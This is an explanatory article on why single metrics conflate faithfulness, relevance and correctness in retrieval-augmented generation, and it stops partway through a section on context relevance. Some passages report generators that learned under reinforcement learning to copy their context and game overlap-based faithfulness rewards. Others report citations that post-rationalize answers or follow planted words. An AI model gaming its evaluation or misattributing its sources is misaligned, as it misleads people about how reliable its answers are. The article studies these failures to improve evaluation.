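# Why one metric cannot separate faithfulness, relevance and correctness in retrieval-augmented generation

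## What is measured when a retrieval-augmented system is scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called the retriever searches a collection of documents for material relevant to a question. It passes what it finds, together with the question, to a large language model, called the generator, which writes the answer. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, trace the method's appeal to the weaknesses of a language model used without retrieval: it produces plausible but false statements, its information goes out of date, and it often lacks information about specialised fields. Replacing a document in the collection is also far cheaper than retraining the model.

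An answer from a retrieval-augmented system can repeat the documents correctly and still be false if the documents are wrong. It can also be true but irrelevant to the question, or correct without any support in the documents. A single score has to cover all of these cases. In the RAG evaluations covered by *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), accuracy is by far the most common metric. It measures whether the answer is correct, but not whether it is relevant to the question or supported by the documents.

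### From question to answer

Before the system takes any questions, its operator cuts the documents into short passages, or chunks. Wu and colleagues consider chunks of 128 tokens enough for question answering (a token is a word or a piece of one), while summaries of long documents may call for 512. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. A database stores the vectors in an index built for fast search. Answering a question takes five steps.

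1. The user sends a query, and the embedding model turns it into a vector of the same kind.
2. The retriever returns the *k* chunks whose vectors lie closest to the query's. Older retrievers match words instead of vectors, and some systems combine the two.
3. A slower and more careful model re-ranks these candidates, so that the most useful come first. Simple systems skip this step.
4. The program assembles the context: it places the best passages in the generator's prompt, next to the question and any instructions.
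5. The generator writes the answer.

In some variants of step 4, the passages alter the model's internal states or output probabilities, but an evaluator can compare an answer with its context only if a person or program can read that context.

Wu and colleagues write the process as two steps. With *q* for the query, *D* for the document collection and $Z_q$ for the retrieved chunks, the first is $\text{Retriever}(q, D) \to Z_q$ and the second is $\text{Generator}(\text{Fusion}(q, Z_q)) \to \text{answer}$. The generator receives $Z_q$ and never *D*, so it cannot quote a document that the retriever missed. It also draws on what it learned in training, which the notation omits. A RAG system is therefore harder to evaluate than a language model alone, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes, because both the retriever and the generator affect the answer and either may cause a bad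 one.

### What an evaluator can see

Someone who scores a RAG system usually has the question, the context and the answer, and sometimes a reference answer that people have accepted in advance as right. Some test collections also mark which documents are relevant to each question. The evaluator does not see where the generator got a statement. A sentence that matches the context may have come from the context or from the model's training.

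Most metrics compare two of these texts, and the choice of texts matters as much as the arithmetic. *RAGChecker* (2024), an evaluation framework, includes two metrics that illustrate this. One is the share of statements in the answer that also appear in the reference answer, and it concerns whether the answer is right. The other is the share of the same statements that appear in the retrieved passages, and it concerns whether the passages support the answer. Only the second can be computed without a reference answer.

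A small case will help to keep such differences in view. An employee asks a company's assistant for the hotel limit per night. The retriever finds the travel policy, but in an old version, where the limit is 150 euros. The current limit is 180 euros. The same passage contains a rule that is still in force, that staff book hotels through the travel desk. Four answers are possible:

- "150 euros", the figure in the passage.
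- "180 euros", a figure that the generator recalls from its training.
- "200 euros".
- "Staff book hotels through the travel desk", a true sentence from the policy.

The evaluator may or may not have a reference answer, which here would be "180 euros".

The stale document and the recalled figure both match known types of failure. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, sorts RAG failures into twelve types on the basis of more than 150 papers. Outdated documents ("recency lag") account for 7.4% of the failures in its taxonomy, and generators that ignore the context and answer from memory ("parametric override") account for 8.1%.

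### Constructs and metrics

Psychologists faced the same underlying problem long before RAG systems existed. They cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they infer it from answers on a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the term "construct" for the attribute that a tester assumes lies behind test performance. A metric is a procedure that yields a number. Cronbach and Meehl use temperature as an example. People first judged heat by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch, physicists found a theory that explained it, and people stopped treating touch as the standard. The metric changed while the construct stayed the same, so the two cannot be the same thing.

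Messick concluded in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, so a score can be a good measure of one thing and a poor measure of another. Messick also distinguished two ways a measure can go wrong. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or too broad and measure something else as well, as when a mathematics test with long written questions gives poor readers lower marks than their mathematics deserves. A test can have both faults at once.

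This vocabulary reached machine learning largely through work on fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argued that computing researchers tend to treat a construct and its measure as the same thing. One of their examples is a family of American models that choose patients for extra medical care. The models were meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they measured need by the cost of care. Black patients with the same needs had incurred lower costs, partly because they had less access to care, and in one such model they made up only 18% of the patients selected. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of costs can produce this result, because the mistake is in treating it as a prediction of need.

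Evaluators of search engines have had a similar difficulty with the word "relevance", which covers many distinct concepts, as Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*. Their first principle for a valid evaluation is to define the target construct, which they call the hardest part. They also warn against treating a user's satisfaction as a sign of a correct answer, since people can be content with a wrong answer and annoyed by a right one. The employee who wanted a hotel limit, for example, could easily be content with any of the three figures.

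### Convergent and discriminant validity

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives two tests of a metric. A metric has convergent validity to the extent that it agrees with independent ways of measuring the same construct. It has discriminant validity to the extent that it responds only to its own construct, and so does not correlate too closely with measures of other constructs.

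A measure should agree with other measures of the same thing, but Campbell and Fiske insisted that its correlation with measures of different things can be too high. Their classic example is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Its subtest on sense of humour correlated at 0.48 with a reading-comprehension task from a test of general mental alertness, but only at 0.30 and 0.31 with two other subtests of social intelligence, so there was little reason to call what it measured a separate social ability.

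A high correlation can also come from the method of measurement. Campbell and Fiske cite ratings from 1920 in which teachers' intelligence correlated with the quality of their voices at 0.63, probably because the raters' general impression of each teacher influenced every mark. They propose measuring several traits by several methods and tabulating all the correlations. Two methods measuring the same trait should agree better than one method measuring two traits. When one language model grades the same answer for both support and relevance, a high correlation between the grades could likewise come from using the same grader for both.

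There is no general limit on how much two measures can correlate and still measure different things. Jacobs and Wallach say that they should correlate only as far as their constructs are related, which allows a good deal of correlation where the constructs are close. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of tests for depression and anxiety, which should be distinct even though the two conditions often occur together. It also notes that one common check, whether a measure predicts outcomes of its own construct better than outcomes of another, has no principled threshold for failure. Measures of different constructs can correlate closely in RAG too. If every document in a collection were true and current, answers that the documents support would nearly always be true, and a measure of support would look like an excellent measure of truth. The hotel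 policy is out of date, so an answer it supports can still be false.

The term "construct conflation" was first applied to RAG evaluation in Guo's thesis, completed in May 2026. The term means treating one metric as a measure of two or more constructs that can vary separately. (Jacobs and Wallach use "conflation" slightly differently, to mean confusing a construct with its measurement.) Guo contributes a theorem that no single continuous score can identify which stage of a pipeline failed. Guo acknowledges that others had already observed the problem in practice, and credits the general idea to Campbell and Fiske, Messick, and Jacobs and Wallach.

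*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied Campbell and Fiske's table to the scoring of machine-written summaries and reported a "conflated validity structure" in the human ratings, which researchers usually use to check automatic metrics. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) surveyed two decades of automatic metrics, including RAG metrics, and concluded that each captures at best some dimensions of quality. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) lists three things that the literature "routinely conflates" when scoring attribution: whether a passage is on the topic, whether the cited evidence supports a generated sentence, and whether evidence supports a short factual claim.

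### Claims, entailment and LLM judges

Metrics for different constructs tend to use the same few tools. The first is claim splitting. An answer may be partly supported and partly invented, so an evaluator, usually with the help of a language model, splits it into claims, which are single statements that can each be true or false. For example, "The limit includes breakfast, and you need your manager's approval" contains two claims. The score is the share of claims that pass some check. Oliva and colleagues describe a commercial framework, Tonic, that measures faithfulness by checking each claim against the context. The score also depends on how finely the answer is split. If one of two claims passes, the score is one half, but if a finer split divides the passing claim into two that both pass, the same answer scores two thirds.

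The second tool, the entailment check, is used to judge each claim. It comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the policy sentence "The nightly limit includes breakfast" contradicts the claim that employees can expense breakfast on top of the limit, and is neutral on whether the limit includes city tax. Simple similarity measures do badly at this task because, as Oliva and colleagues note, a sentence and its negation can have very similar vectors. On short factual claims with human labels, Ding and colleagues found that models trained for entailment or for checking support scored between 0.81 and 0.89, while word overlap and other surface measures scored roughly 0.60. These scores are the probability that a supported claim is rated higher than an unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance.

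Entailment checkers are less dependable than those figures suggest. One checker in the same audit scored 0.90 on short answers from one dataset but 0.53, barely better than chance, on long answers from another. Two other trained models reached 0.72 and 0.85 on the long answers, so the low score reflects a weakness in that particular model more than in entailment as a method. Still, a practitioner could not have predicted the failure from the checker's good result on the first dataset.

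The third tool is the LLM judge, a language model that is told in a prompt what to look for and returns a score or verdict. It can do the work of the other two tools or replace them with a single grade. LLM judges often agree with people better than older metrics do, and Oliva and colleagues report that agreement improves when the judge has to explain its rating. They also report that judges may favour long, polished answers over accurate ones, and that different prompts can produce different scores for the same quality. In Ding and colleagues' audit, a prompted judge avoided the collapse on long answers but was not the best scorer everywhere. It also cost about a hundred times as much as the automatic scorers and did not always return the same verdict.

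Thomas and colleagues treat LLM judges as third-party assessors, like hired annotators who never had the question themselves. Both have biases, and on this view the useful comparison is with the judgement of a person who needed the answer. Another risk, more specific to LLM judges, is that a system may use the same judge that scores it. At a 2024 RAG competition whose organisers used an LLM judge called UMBRELA, Clarke and Dietz entered a system that re-ranked its results according to UMBRELA's own output, and it rated well. Because the system and the evaluation shared a procedure, their agreement was no evidence that a searcher would have found the results any better.

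## Faithfulness to the retrieved text

An answer is faithful when its claims follow from the retrieved passages. Es, James and colleagues (2023) gave this definition in *Ragas* and released an open-source program of the same name that scores faithfulness. They wanted the passages to be usable as justification for the answer, which matters in fields such as law, where information keeps changing. Other authors call this property groundedness. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the passages are true, so in the hotel example "150 euros" is faithful and "180 euros" is not.

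### The Ragas score

Ragas needs the question, the context and the answer, but no reference answer. It uses a language model (GPT-3.5 in the 2023 experiments) to analyse the text, and calculates faithfulness in three steps.

1. The program gives the model the question and the answer, and asks it to write one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. Having the question allows the model to turn a fragment such as "14 March 1879" into a full statement. The resulting set of statements is $S$.
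2. The program gives the model the context and the statements, and asks whether the information in the context supports each one. The model writes a brief explanation for each statement before it answers yes or no. The statements that receive a yes form the set $V$.
3. The score is the share of statements that passed:

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

The program's documentation page, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, gives an example. The question is where and when Einstein was born, and the context describes him as a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879. The answer to be scored is "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879." Step 1 splits this answer into two statements, one about the country and one about the date. Only the first follows from the context, so $F = 1/2 = 0.5$. With the right date, the score would be $2/2 = 1$.

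This fraction weights every statement equally. An answer that gave the wrong date but added eight supported remarks about Einstein's career would score 9/10, even though it got half of the question wrong.

To test the score, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which the language model had not seen in training. For each page, ChatGPT answered a question once with the page's text and once without it, and two people judged which answer was more faithful to the page. Ragas gave the higher score to the answer the people chose in 95% of the comparisons. Agreement was 72% when ChatGPT was asked to rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10, and 54% when it was asked to pick the more faithful answer. Splitting the answer into statements therefore helped a great deal. But the two answers were easy to tell apart, because one was based on the page and the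 other was written without any information about the events. The result is weak evidence that a system with a score of 0.85 is more faithful than one with 0.80.

The formula in Ragas' current documentation is the same as in 2023, but the software around it has changed. Developers now choose the judging model themselves through a new programming interface, and they can replace the language model in step 2 with a small free classifier called HHEM-2.1-Open. Two published Ragas scores may therefore come from different checkers, and the choice of checker can affect the score. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the supplied text only partly covers, used its own LLM judge to look for added claims. A stronger judge found many more added claims in the same responses, and the comparison between the two systems under test depended on which judge did the scoring.

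### Claims that the context does not mention

Ragas' documentation also describes faithfulness as being "factually consistent" with the context. Consistency is weaker than support, because two texts are consistent as long as they could both be true at once. "Einstein was born in Ulm" is consistent with the context in the example but does not follow from it, so it fails under the Ragas procedure.

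DeepEval, another open-source framework, also extracts the claims and computes the share that pass, including claims that the context neither supports nor contradicts. According to its documentation page, *Faithfulness*, a claim passes if it does not contradict any fact in the context. HexDocs' *Faithfulness Metric*, which documents a third-party port of DeepEval, explains that the judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify, and that the score is the share of claims that are supported or impossible to verify.

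Suppose that the answer in the example had been "Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany, on 20 March 1879". The two rules then give different scores:

| Claim | Relation to the context | Ragas | DeepEval (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein was born in Germany | Follows from it | Passes | Passes |
| Einstein was born in Ulm | Not mentioned | Fails | Passes |
| Einstein was born on 20 March 1879 | Contradicts it | Fails | Fails |
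| **Score** | | **1/3** | **2/3** |

DeepEval has an option that stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful, but it is off by default. The documentation is inconsistent about this. According to its FAQ, a true claim counts as unfaithful if the retrieved text lacks it, but the default calculation does not apply this stricter rule.

DeepEval also has a mode that combines the two rules. A separate judging model scores three criteria: whether the context supports every claim (weight 2), whether no claim contradicts the context (weight 1), and how much of the answer is based on the context (weight 1). The final score is the weighted mean. If an answer consists entirely of claims that the context does not mention, a perfect judge would give 0, 1 and 0, for a final score of $(2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0)/4 = 0.25$. The same answer scores 1 in the default mode, although both scores are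 called "faithfulness".

A biomedical study shows how far the looser rule can depart from support. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 questions from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions and answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers and, through DeepEval, also graded them. Bal and Puhan also ran the system without passages as a lower bound. The five retrieval systems had average faithfulness scores between 0.893 and 0.902, while the system without passages averaged 0.978. Chance does not explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for the system without passages runs from 0.965 to 0.990 and no retrieval system's interval extends above 0.922.

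Bal and Puhan describe the metric in their text as a test of whether the context supports every claim. By that description, the system without passages should have scored about zero, because an empty context supports no claims. In a note to their results, they explain its high score by saying that an answer cannot contradict passages that do not exist. The same answers scored only 0.287 on answer relevancy, another metric, against 0.658 to 0.701 for the real systems. Many of them may have been refusals, since Bal and Puhan prompted the model to reply that it had insufficient evidence whenever the documents fell short.

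Poor retrieval can have the same effect as an empty context. A generator might ignore its passages and make ten claims. If good passages support five of the claims, contradict two and don't mention the other three, the answer scores 0.8 on the looser rule and 0.5 on the stricter one. If the retriever instead returns passages on an unrelated subject, they neither support nor contradict any of the claims, so the looser score rises to 1 and the stricter score falls to 0. Someone tuning a retriever by the looser score could therefore make it worse while the score improved.

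The stricter rule also has drawbacks. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* applied Ragas to twenty responses that its author had labelled by hand. Fifteen contained at least one unsupported or added claim, and five were clean. Ragas scored all twenty below 1, and no cut-off separated the clean responses from the rest. Its verdicts matched the author's labels in fifteen cases, the same number as if every response had been flagged automatically. The statements it counted as unsupported included advice, sums worked out from the supplied figures, and "I don't have that information".

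The sample is only twenty responses, but each of these cases points to a real difficulty. A sum follows from the figures in the context, so a judge that rejects it is stricter than the definition of Es and colleagues. Advice is often not the kind of statement that a passage could support. "I don't have that information" is a remark about the context, and it is the right response when the context lacks the information. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* does not call these difficulties a flaw in Ragas, but concludes that metrics like it, which measure whether a response stays within its context, are unsuitable where the context is incomplete by design and the system should hold back.

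The stricter rule is still the better choice for systems meant to answer from their documents, because only it measures support. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit from October, adopts this rule and fails unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones. It separately checks whether the documents were current on the date of the decision. The looser rule measures whether an answer conflicts with the documents. That can be useful to know about an assistant that is allowed to add general knowledge, but it is a different property and needs a different name.

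### Support and reliance

Even under the stricter rule, the generator may have written a faithful answer from memory. The context can support a claim without reliance, which here means the generator's use of the context to produce that claim.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, drew this distinction for citations, the numbered references that many systems attach to their statements. Their terms differ from those of Ragas. What they call the correctness of a citation is support, the property that Ragas calls faithfulness, applied to one statement and one document. They reserve "citation faithfulness" for something more demanding. If $s$ is a statement and $a_j$ is the document cited for it, the citation is faithful when three conditions hold:

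- $a_j$ is one of the documents that the system retrieved;
- $a_j$ supports $s$;
- $a_j$ had a causal influence on $s$.

The third condition is reliance. Wallat and colleagues illustrate it with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system has two documents, one stating that the capital of Germany is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. It answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites both.

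If the model took the answer from document 1, its citation of document 1 is faithful. If it already had the answer from training and then looked for a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The citation of document 2 is also post-rationalized, and it is wrong because the document contains the word "Berlin" but does not state that Berlin is the capital. A model can also rely on a document to produce a statement that the document does not support.

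Neither a reader nor a metric can tell the faithful citation of document 1 from the post-rationalized one. Let $m(q, c, a)$ be any metric computed from the question, the context and the answer. If one generator takes "Berlin" from document 1 and another produces it from its parameters, $q$, $c$ and $a$ are identical for the two, so $m$ must give both the same score. A better judge or a finer way of splitting claims would not change this, because the texts do not show where the generator got the answer.

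Low support is more informative than high support about whether a model relied on the retrieved text. Details missing from the text must have come from somewhere else, but high support does not show that the model used the text. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that in a scientific question answering competition, two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ranked above a pipeline built to correct its own retrieval and citations. The pipeline scored 0.784 on Ragas faithfulness, while the frontier models scored far lower, although their answers were highly relevant to the questions. Records of individual runs also showed that GPT-5.5 was good at picking out the relevant documents from a noisy context, but that the details of its answers typically did not come from them.

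Reliance may not matter to a reader checking a single fact, who can open the cited document and find the statement there. Wallat and colleagues argue that it does matter in law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that checking support is itself difficult, and readers have to place some trust in how the system reached its answer. Reliance also matters when documents change. A generator that answers from memory may give the same limit as one that reads the travel policy, but it will go on giving that limit after someone updates the file.

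### Tests that change the documents

An experimenter has to intervene to tell the two generators apart. If the experimenter edits document 1 to name Bonn as the capital, a generator that reads its documents will answer "Bonn" and one that relies on memory will answer "Berlin". The evidence for reliance is the difference between the two answers, so a single output cannot provide it.

Guo builds a definition on this idea but removes the document instead of editing it. A document receives credit for a claim to the extent that the claim would change if the document were missing from the context. Guo gives the practical reason that trust depends on whether the output would be different without the cited source. Not everyone will accept that, under this definition, a document can get no credit even if the model used it. For example, if a model reads "Berlin" in document 1 but also learned it in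 training, removing the document leaves the answer unchanged. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. They say that if someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same one from other evidence or from memory. A changed answer is therefore good evidence that the model relied on the document, but an unchanged answer does not settle whether it did.

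Their own experiment instead added irrelevant material to the context. If a model cites documents for their content, this should not affect its citations as long as the answer stays the same. The four-step test used Command R+, which Cohere had trained specifically to answer from retrieved documents, and questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real questions with answers in Wikipedia.

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved documents and attached citations to particular phrases.
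2. The experimenters took one of the cited phrases, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to another document with no facts around it.
3. The model answered the question again, with the altered document in its context.
4. The experimenters checked whether the model now cited the altered document.

When the phrase was planted in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of the tests (116 of 936). The figure was 57% for documents that were relevant to the question but uncited in the first answer, and 55% for documents that the first answer had already cited for something else. These percentages cover only the cases in which the new answer repeated the old phrase, which were 63 to 70% of the total.

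Wallat and colleagues summarise the result as post-rationalization in "up to 57% of the citations", and Guo repeats the figure as a finding about current RAG systems in general. Both statements go further than the experiment. The 57% is the share of cases, in one kind of test on one model, in which a planted phrase attracted a citation. Nobody measured how many of the model's ordinary citations pointed to documents it had not relied on. A new citation does not prove that the model had ignored the old source, because Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase and could cite the planted document alongside the one it had used. Wallat and colleagues also caution that the test assumes inserting irrelevant text does not change how the model arrives at its answer, and confirming that would require examining the model's internal states. The experiment does show that the citations often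 followed matching words, and a citation produced that way is poor evidence of where a statement came from.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with tighter rules and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each sentence of an answer had to end with exactly one citation, so the model could cite the altered passage only by replacing the original citation. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then appended four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the context.

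They also added a control that the original experiment lacked. A count of how often the model cites an altered passage does not show how often the alteration was the cause, so they subtracted the rate at which the model cites the same passage with nothing planted in it:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design. Khan and Bhuyan ran the model without any randomness, so removing the planted words restores the original context and the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage. The control matters much more for passages that the answer had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan picked these passages because they were cited, so the model cited them 100% of the time without any planted words, counting a citation anywhere in the answer. With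 planted words, it cited them in 79 to 90% of the tests, which would look like very frequent post-rationalization without the control. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the effect of planting was between 11 and 20 percentage points.

On the newer study's main measure, relevant but uncited passages, the effect was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web text. These rates are well below 57%, but the two experiments differ in the model, the citation rules and the treatment of answers that did not repeat the planted words, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. Within the newer study, the same model under the same prompt was about five times as easy to mislead on one collection as on another, so a rate from a single collection does not describe the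 model in general.

Khan and Bhuyan also examined whether training a model to give correct answers improves its citations. They tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. On Natural Questions, the agents followed the planted words in 12.8 to 14.7% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the original model. None did significantly better than the original on any of the four sets, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large benefit but not a small one. It also gave every model the same fixed passages, although the agents had been trained to run their own searches, and a benefit might appear only when they do so. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the rewards did not depend on which passage a sentence cited.

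Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of these tests. The altered passage does contain the words of the claim, and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, so citing the altered passage could count as following instructions. Reading a sample of the cases by hand would show how often this explanation fits, but they have not done so. The explanation is hard to defend in the Heath Ledger case, because a better source was available and the four planted words made little sense where they stood. The tests therefore give firmer evidence about how models choose citations than about how they find answers. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) starts from Wallat and colleagues' definition and examines the model's internal workings to find out how it produces a citation.

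Researchers also use the word "faithfulness" for a property of a model's reasoning. Khan and Bhuyan mention 2025 work by Xu and colleagues, which found that the written reasoning of two of the same search agents did not always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers. A model could describe its search accurately and still cite the wrong passage. Calling a system "faithful" may therefore refer to support, to the absence of contradiction, to reliance or to written reasoning that matches what the model did, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

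### Generators that copy their context

A generator that repeats a passage word for word satisfies both support and reliance, even if the passage doesn't answer the question. Each of its claims follows from the context, so $|V| = |S|$ and the Ragas score is 1. If someone edits the passage, the output changes with it.

Developers have begun to use reference-free judges to guide the training of generators as well as to evaluate them. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained generators by reinforcement learning on substitutes for the judges' criteria that take little compute and are calculated from the words in the texts. When the reward included overlap between answer and context, the generators learned to copy the context.

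Copying lowered accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research papers. Counting only answers that a model stated itself, the untrained model was right 51% of the time, while the models trained with the pipeline's own training program averaged 21%. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74), although a reference-free judge would rate the copied text as highly faithful. Accuracy fell because the copied text replaced the answer. When a model stated its answer first and copied afterwards, the only harm was the superfluous text.

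The copying appeared in three families of models and on both the general and the medical benchmark. It also occurred in every case on papers published after the models' training had ended, so the models were copying the text they were given, not text they had memorised. In a controlled comparison over six matched sets of runs, adding a penalty for bad formatting, a standard defence against gaming, raised the rate of word-for-word copying from 0.27 with cleaning alone to 0.99.

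These generators were trained on crude word-based rewards, not Ragas scores, so the study does not show that training on a Ragas score would lead to the same result. But the Ragas formula would not prevent it, because a copied passage gets the maximum score.

Ragas also returned no faithfulness score for 28 to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. Averaging only the scored answers can hide these failures. If 41 answers out of 100 have no score and the other 59 score 1, the reported mean is 1.0, but it would be 0.59 if the missing scores counted as zero. Neither figure measures the faithfulness of all 100 answers, so readers need to know the share of unscored answers to judge the mean.

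## Relevance of the passages and of the answer

A generator that copies its context can score perfectly on faithfulness without answering the question, so evaluators usually score relevance as well. Relevance has at least two meanings in RAG evaluation. Context relevance is whether the retrieved passages bear on the question, and answer relevance is whether the answer addresses it. In the hotel example, the travel policy is relevant to the question about the nightly limit, but the answer "Staff book hotels through the travel desk" is not. Conversely, if the retriever returned the parking rules, the generator could still give a relevant answer from memory.

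### Guessing the question from the answer

Es and colleagues call an answer relevant if it addresses the question directly and appropriately. Ragas tests this by working from the answer back to the question, on the idea that someone who sees only a relevant answer should be able to guess the question.

1. The program gives a language model the answer, without the user's question, and asks it to write a question that the answer would fit. It collects $n$ such questions, $q_1$ to $q_n$.
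2. An embedding model turns these questions and the user's question $q$ into vectors.
3. The score is the average similarity between the generated questions and the real one, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(E(q_i), E(q)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the user's question has the vector (3, 4) and the three generated questions have the vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (0, 5). All four vectors have length 5, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 25. The cosines are 25/25, 24/25 and 20/25, and their mean is $AR = (1 + 0.96 + 0.80)/3 = 0.92$.

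Ragas' current documentation page, *Response Relevancy*, gives the same formula, with three generated questions as the default. In its example, a direct answer to "When was the first super bowl?" scores 0.917, because even a good generated question rarely matches the user's wording exactly. The score is based on cosine similarity, so it is not a percentage and can be negative, although this seldom happens in practice.

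### A wrong answer, a refusal and half an answer

The calculation ignores whether the answer is true. "The hotel limit is 180 euros per night" and "The hotel limit is 200 euros per night" both suggest the question "What is the hotel limit per night?", so the wrong answer scores about as well as the right one. *RESIN* (2026), which uses the metric to evaluate a retrieval method, warns that an incorrect answer can still be relevant. This design is sensible, since a score that fell whenever an answer was false would measure both relevance and correctness, but it means the score cannot substitute for a measure of correctness. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), metrics that judged the answer without a reference answer correlated only weakly with the study's reference scores for overall quality.

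The wording of an answer affects its relevance score more than its correctness does. A model given only "180 euros" cannot infer that the question was about hotels, so this short and correct answer would probably score lower than a full sentence with the wrong figure.

Similarity alone would give a high score to a refusal such as "I don't know the hotel limit per night", because a model can guess the question from it. The Ragas procedure therefore also has the model flag evasive answers as noncommittal. According to AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation of the metric, the score becomes 0 if the model sets this flag for every generated question.

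A refusal doesn't supply what the user asked for, so a low score is defensible. But when the context lacks the limit, a system that invents "200 euros" would score far better than one that rightly refuses. Someone choosing between two systems by answer relevance alone would pick the one that guesses. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) left unanswerable questions out of their validation study for *ragR*, a package that brings Ragas-style metrics to the programming language R, because the metrics are not designed to score refusals.

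Ragas illustrates an incomplete answer with the question "Where is France and what is it's capital?" Given the answer "France is in western Europe", the model writes questions about location only, which are less similar to the original than questions about both location and capital would be. The size of the penalty depends on the embeddings rather than on how much is missing. If questions about location had the vector (1, 0), questions about the capital (0, 1) and the combined question (1, 1), an answer that gave only the location would score 0.71. The penalty could be smaller with real embeddings, because all of these questions are about France.

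Unnecessary material also lowers the score, because the model may write questions about the additions. Es and colleagues intended both penalties. A score of 0.75 could therefore mean that the answer omits something, adds something, or is slightly off the subject, and these faults need different repairs. The question alone also does not always determine what a complete answer should contain. For example, a metric without access to the rule that city tax is extra may rate "180 euros" as complete.

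The original test of the metric mostly tested completeness. Es and colleagues used the 50 Wikipedia pages from their faithfulness experiment and produced the less relevant answers by telling ChatGPT to answer "in an incomplete manner". Ragas agreed with people on which of two answers was more relevant in 78% of cases, compared with 52% when ChatGPT rated the answers directly and 40% when ChatGPT picked the better one. Agreement was lower than for faithfulness, which Es and colleagues attributed to the often subtle differences between the answers. The experiment did not test whether the metric gives a low score to a complete answer to the wrong question.

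Rehman and colleagues compared their version of the metric with two human annotators on 90 answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. After the scores were converted to a three-point scale, the metric matched the annotators on 80 to 90% of the answers, depending on the document. Both annotators had rated every answer about the first two documents fully relevant, so a metric that always gave full marks would have matched them perfectly on those documents. On *Alice*, the annotators found a few weaker answers, but the metric did not give low scores to the same ones, and agreement corrected for chance was slightly below zero (−0.066). The study provides no evidence that the metric can find weak answers, though it included too few of them to show that it can't.

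Other evaluators include correctness in relevance. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025), which describes a RAG competition entry, contains a judge prompt headed "relevance (correctness)". The judge gives 2 to a correct answer with no irrelevant content, 1 to a useful answer that may contain irrelevant content, 0 to a refusal and −1 to a response that does not answer the question at all. "200 euros" has no obvious place on this scale, since it addresses the question but is neither correct nor useful. The scale also ranks a refusal above an off-topic answer, whereas Ragas gives refusals the lowest score that normally occurs. Two evaluations that both measure "relevance" could therefore rank the same systems differently.

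### Focus in the retrieved passages

For passages, Es and colleagues define relevance as focus: the context should contain only information needed to answer the question. Long contexts cost more to process, and models often use information in the middle of them poorly. Ragas originally asked a language model to copy out the sentences that could help answer the question, and calculated

$$CR = \frac{\text{number of extracted sentences}}{\text{total number of sentences in the context}}$$

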